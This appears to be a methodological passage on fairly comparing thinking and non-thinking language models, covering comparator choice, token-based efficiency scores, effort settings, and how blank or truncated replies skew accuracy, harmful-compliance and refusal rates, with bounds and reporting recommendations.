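Some always-thinking models have no closely related non-thinking model to compare them with. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) had this problem with Google's Gemini models, so on each benchmark they compared Gemini with the most accurate non-thinking model from any developer. They argue that the best available alternative is the relevant comparison because a customer can't buy a frontier model with its reasoning removed. They acknowledge that the result mixes the effect of thinking with general differences in ability.

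The results from *ReasonLab* show how much the choice of comparator matters. GPT-5.4 scored 73.94% with thinking on. The best non-thinking model on the same 4,348 questions was Llama-4-Maverick, with 63.55%, so the gap was 10.39 points. Because GPT-5.4 can also run without thinking, the formula can split that gap:

10.39 = (73.94 − 61.20) + (61.20 − 63.55) = 12.74 − 2.35

Thinking added 12.74 points to GPT-5.4's score. Without thinking, GPT-5.4 scored 2.35 points below Llama-4-Maverick, so its lead with thinking was 10.39 points. Against a weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B, the lead would have been 20.84 points, although the effect of thinking on GPT-5.4 would have been the same. GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.65%, which is 7.10 points above Llama-4-Maverick, but its thinking can't be turned off, so nobody can tell how much of that lead comes from thinking.

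Wani and colleagues also take the number of tokens into account. Their score is:

Token Economy Score = accuracy gain in percentage points / (tokens from the thinking model / tokens from the comparator)

A score above 1 means accuracy rose by more than one point for each multiple of the comparator's token count. They present this threshold as a convention because the value of an extra correct answer depends on what the answer is used for.

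Suppose a thinking model is 20 points more accurate than its comparator and writes 4,000 tokens per question. If the comparator writes 200 tokens, the thinking model uses 20 times as many and scores 20 / 20 = 1. If the comparator writes 1,000 tokens with its accuracy unchanged, the score is 20 / 4 = 5. The thinking model's score is five times as high in the second case, although its own accuracy and token count are the same. The score is therefore hard to interpret without both models' accuracy and token counts.

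Non-thinking models can also fail to stop. On a test of instruction following, a version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 tokens without reasoning and 48,000 with it. Wani and colleagues suspected endless repetition or a similar fault, and they disclose that they left the pair out of their averages. That is reasonable for a measure of typical efficiency, but a tester who excludes runaway text from the non-thinking model should not count runaway traces against the thinking model.

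### Equal tokens and highest settings

Giving both models the same number of tokens shows which one does better within a fixed allowance. The result can change with the allowance, as it did for Qwen3-8B in Nie and colleagues' tests. Companies can also charge very different prices for the same number of tokens. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on workflows using tools such as email and calendars. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per attempt as Claude Opus 4.6, counting both input and output, at a ninth of the price. A customer with a limited budget would learn more from a comparison at equal cost.

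For their main results, Ye and colleagues ran all 14 models at the highest reasoning setting each one offered. This shows what the models can do when cost and waiting time don't matter. They then reran two of the models at lower settings on 161 tasks, and counted a task as solved only if the model passed it all three times.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always thinks, solved 32.3% of the tasks at its low setting, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high, a gain of 23.6 points from low to high. GPT-5.4 solved 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2% at the same settings, a range of only 3.7 points, or six tasks. Gemini's rank therefore depends on the setting. At high, it beat Gemini 3 Flash (48.4%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (42.2%), which also ran at their highest settings. At low or medium, it would have ranked below both.

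The highest effort setting isn't always the best. GPT-5.4 solved two more tasks at medium than at high, though that difference could easily be chance. Wani and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 1.7 points when they raised its effort from high to maximum.

Effort levels can also change more than the amount of thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro made an average of 5.9 tool calls per attempt at low effort and 11.6 at high effort. Its gain at high effort could come from better reasoning, looking up more information, or both. To separate these causes, a tester would have to fix the number of tool calls, but the task would then no longer resemble ordinary use.

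Gemini's gain on these tasks is much larger than the 2.02 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained on multiple-choice questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and settings differ. Still, a small gain on questions answered with one letter is a poor guide to how more thinking affects long tasks.

### One set of replies, three rates

All these designs have a problem when one model returns more empty replies than the other. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models. The non-thinking model answers every request and helps with 200 of them, so its rate of harmful compliance is 20%. The always-thinking model answers 850 requests, helps with 170 of those, and returns empty replies to the other 150.

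| How the tester scores the 150 blanks | Calculation | Rate for the always-thinking model | Which model looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 170 / 850 | 20% | Neither |
| Counts them as refusals | 170 / 1,000 | 17% | The always-thinking model |
| Assumes all would have been harmful | (170 + 150) / 1,000 | 32% | The non-thinking model |

The result depends entirely on the scoring rule. If 30 of the 150 blanks (20%) would have been harmful answers, the two models are equally willing to help. If more than 30 would have been, the always-thinking model is more willing.

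The 17% figure correctly measures the share of requests for which the user got harmful help under that output cap. It is not a fair measure of how often the model refuses, because the user could raise the cap or send the request again.

Published definitions often don't cover blank replies. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety in several languages, calculates its attack success rate by scoring a reply 1 if it fulfils the harmful request and 0 if the model refuses. A truncated reply fits neither score. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts a blocked request with no output as a refusal. That makes sense when a safety filter blocked the request, but if a tester applied the same rule to every blank reply, running out of tokens would count as a refusal and could improve a model's refusal rate.

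Faults in the service can cause the same error. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The published paper withdraws the figure because the supposed refusals were Anthropic API failures caused by a lack of capacity.

Counting blank answers as refusals can make a model look safer on harmful requests but overcautious on harmless ones. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a model refused 5 of 100 harmless prompts and ran out of tokens on another 21, so its rate of needless refusals is 26% if blanks count as refusals and 5% if they don't.

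Tests of ability usually give a blank answer zero. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave zero to all 860 failed replies in a run of 36,227. Safety guardrails caused the 47 failures from Claude Fable 5. A zero is fair for measuring whether the customer got a useful analysis, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was unable to write one.

### Why leaving out the blanks misleads

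Leaving out the blanks looks neutral, since it credits the model with neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. But it gives the right rate only if the missing answers would have been harmful as often as the ones that arrived. Let b be the share of replies that are blank, p the harmful rate among the answers that arrived and m the rate the missing answers would have had. The full rate is:

full rate = (1 − b)p + bm

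Subtracting this from p gives the error from leaving out the blanks:

p − full rate = b(p − m)

In the example, b is 0.15 and p is 20%. If 60% of the missing answers would have been harmful, the full rate is 26%, and leaving them out makes the model look 6 points safer than it is. If none would have been harmful, the full rate is 17%, and leaving them out makes the model look 3 points less safe than it is.

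There is good reason to expect m and p to differ. A model may refuse an obviously criminal request after a few tokens of reasoning, but take much longer on a request that could come from a nurse or a poisoner, as it reconsiders what the user wants and which rule applies. The longest traces are the most likely to reach the cap, so borderline requests would be overrepresented among the blank answers. The model may also be more likely to give harmful help with those requests than with obviously criminal ones.

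Suppose the 1,000 requests are half obvious and half borderline. The always-thinking model answers all 500 obvious ones and helps with 30 of them (6%). It answers 350 of the borderline ones and helps with 140 (40%). The totals are still 850 answers and 170 harmful ones. If 40% of the 150 missing borderline answers would also have been harmful, they would add another 60, for a full rate of 230 out of 1,000, or 23%. The non-thinking model's rate is 20%, so leaving out the blanks makes the two models look equal.

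Comparing the models only on requests that both answered is an improvement. Suppose the non-thinking model helps with 6% of the obvious requests and 34% of the borderline ones, which gives its total of 200. On the 850 requests that both answered, we would expect it to help with about 149, or 17.5%, compared with 20% for the always-thinking model. This correctly shows that the always-thinking model is more willing to help, but it puts the gap at 2.5 points instead of 3 because the shared requests include too few borderline ones, where the models differ.

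A token limit can cut off a thinking model's attempts far more often on some mathematics tests than on others. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, gave two small hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, a limit of 16,384 tokens. With thinking on, the 4B model reached the limit in 3.6% of its attempts at Portuguese school-exam questions and in 89.6% of its attempts at AIME problems in English. It reached the limit in 47.7% of its attempts at the same AIME problems translated into Portuguese, so difficulty wasn't the only cause.

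Averaged over the two models, 13.4% of the attempts at the English AIME problems were correct. About the same share finished, so leaving out the unfinished attempts would have given an accuracy of almost 100%. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, the average accuracy was about 80%. Counting unfinished attempts as wrong had therefore greatly understated accuracy, while leaving them out would have overstated it by about 20 points.

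The low limit also reversed the apparent effect of thinking. At 16,384 tokens, the models got 55.8% of the English attempts right with thinking off and 13.4% with it on. With the higher limit, they scored well above 55.8% with thinking on. This comparison isn't quite even, because 27.9% of the attempts with thinking off also reached the lower limit and might have improved with more tokens. But the result at 16,384 tokens doesn't show that thinking made these models worse at mathematics.

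Blanks can also cluster on particular questions. In the larger run of *The LALA Benchmark*, each model received 2,131 reworded versions of the test questions. The reasoning version of Ministral 3 14B failed on 757 of them, including every version of 23 questions. Random failures would almost never produce that pattern. Even if truncation was not the cause, leaving out the failures would have removed those 23 questions from this model's test but not from the other models' tests.

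The link between sensitivity and trace length is still an assumption for harmful requests. A tester can check it by comparing the number of reasoning tokens used on clear and borderline requests, with a token cap high enough that nearly every reply finishes.

### Putting bounds on the missing replies

A tester who doesn't know what the blanks would have contained can still work out the lowest and highest rates they allow. Let N be the number of requests, H the number of harmful answers and M the number of blanks:

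lowest rate = H / N

highest rate = (H + M) / N

The two ends of the range differ by M / N, the share of blanks. In the example, the range runs from 17% to 32%. The non-thinking model's 20% lies inside it, so the test can't show which model is more willing to help. If both models return blanks, the tester can rank them only when their ranges don't overlap.

Recovering some of the missing answers narrows the range. Suppose the tester reruns the 150 blanks with a higher cap and gets 130 answers, of which 60 are harmful. The always-thinking model now has 230 harmful answers and 20 blanks, so its range is 23% to 25%, entirely above 20%. This range accounts for the missing replies but not for chance. If the two sets of replies were independent samples, a gap of 3 points would be within the normal variation for 1,000 requests. A paired test on the same requests, like the one Latif and colleagues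 ran on Qwen3, might detect a smaller gap.

A judge model can also run out of tokens, as happened in Taşaltı and colleagues' audit of CoT-Pass@k, a measure intended to separate sound mathematical reasoning from lucky guesses. The ordinary measure, Pass@64, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. CoT-Pass@64 counts a solution only if the judge also approves the reasoning. A large gap between the two would suggest that many correct answers came from bad reasoning.

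The judge assesses each correct solution three times, and the solution passes if approvals outnumber rejections. A judgment that runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict counts as neither. A solution with one approval, one rejection and one unfinished judgment therefore fails, but it would have passed if the third judgment had finished and been an approval.

When Google's Gemma 4 judged the solutions from the Qwen3.5 models, it hit its limit in 33% to 54% of judgments, depending on the model and the competition. For thinking models, the gap between the two measures averaged 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6 judging the same solutions.

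Taşaltı and colleagues then recalculated the gap as if every unfinished judgment had been an approval. Under Gemma 4, 92.7% of the gap disappeared, leaving about 0.4 points, so missing verdicts could account for nearly all of it. Some of the unfinished judgments might have ended in rejection, so the true gap could be larger than 0.4 points.

The same method can also show that a finding is sound. For the older Qwen2.5 models, the gap was 19.7 points under Qwen3.6 and 19.9 under Gemma 4. Counting every unfinished judgment as an approval reduced the gap to 15.2 and 12.5 points, so most of it came from verdicts that the judges had given.

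This recalculation gives only one of the two bounds. The original 5.7 points is not the worst case, because a solution with one approval and two unfinished judgments passes under the normal rule but would fail if both unfinished judgments had been rejections. To find the other bound, a tester can count every missing verdict as a rejection, which amounts to requiring two approvals out of three. In the researchers' separate experiment with deliberately altered solutions, this stricter rule lowered the acceptance rate by 1.7 to 5.3 points for Qwen3.6 and by 2 to 11 points for a small DeepSeek judge, depending on the type of alteration.

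A safety test with a judge model needs to allow for both missing answers and missing verdicts. Suppose that the judge in the first example labels 170 of the 850 answers harmful and 630 safe, and gives no verdict on the other 50. With the 150 blanks, 200 results are now unknown, and the range for the share of harmful answers widens to 17% to 37%.

Sometimes there are too few results for bounds to be useful. Taşaltı and colleagues included a model in their main comparison only if both judges had given verdicts on at least 30 of its correct solutions in every condition. Otherwise they dropped the model from all conditions, so each average covered the same models. This keeps the comparison fair, but the conclusions don't apply to the models with the most missing results.

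### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a comparison between a thinking and a non-thinking model:

- **The setting requested.** This includes the effort level or budget and the service that handled the request. OpenRouter turned three different budgets into one amount of thinking for GPT-5.1.
- **The reasoning tokens used.** A report should give these for each condition, along with the share of replies that used none. An average alone would not reveal that GPT-5 reasoned on 18.2% of questions in its "off" condition.
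- **The output cap.** The report should state whether the trace and the answer shared it. Preet and colleagues gave thinking models extra tokens for reasoning, so their results show the benefit of thinking plus a larger allowance.
- **The share of empty replies in each condition.** An overall share can conceal a large difference between the models. The tester should separate truncation, safety filters and technical faults where the records allow it, and say how many retries each model had. On harmful requests, every retry is another chance for the model to help.
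- **The scoring rule.** It should cover blanks, unfinished answers and missing verdicts from the judge. Even complete replies can be sensitive to the rule. One prompt in *ReasonLab* made models write practice answers before the real one, and reading the first answer instead of the last would have cut accuracy from 52.96% to 22.50%.
- **The bounds.** The report should give the lowest and highest rates that the missing results allow. In the invented example, the always-thinking model's entry would read "17% to 32%, with 15% of replies empty", next to 20% for the non-thinking model with none.
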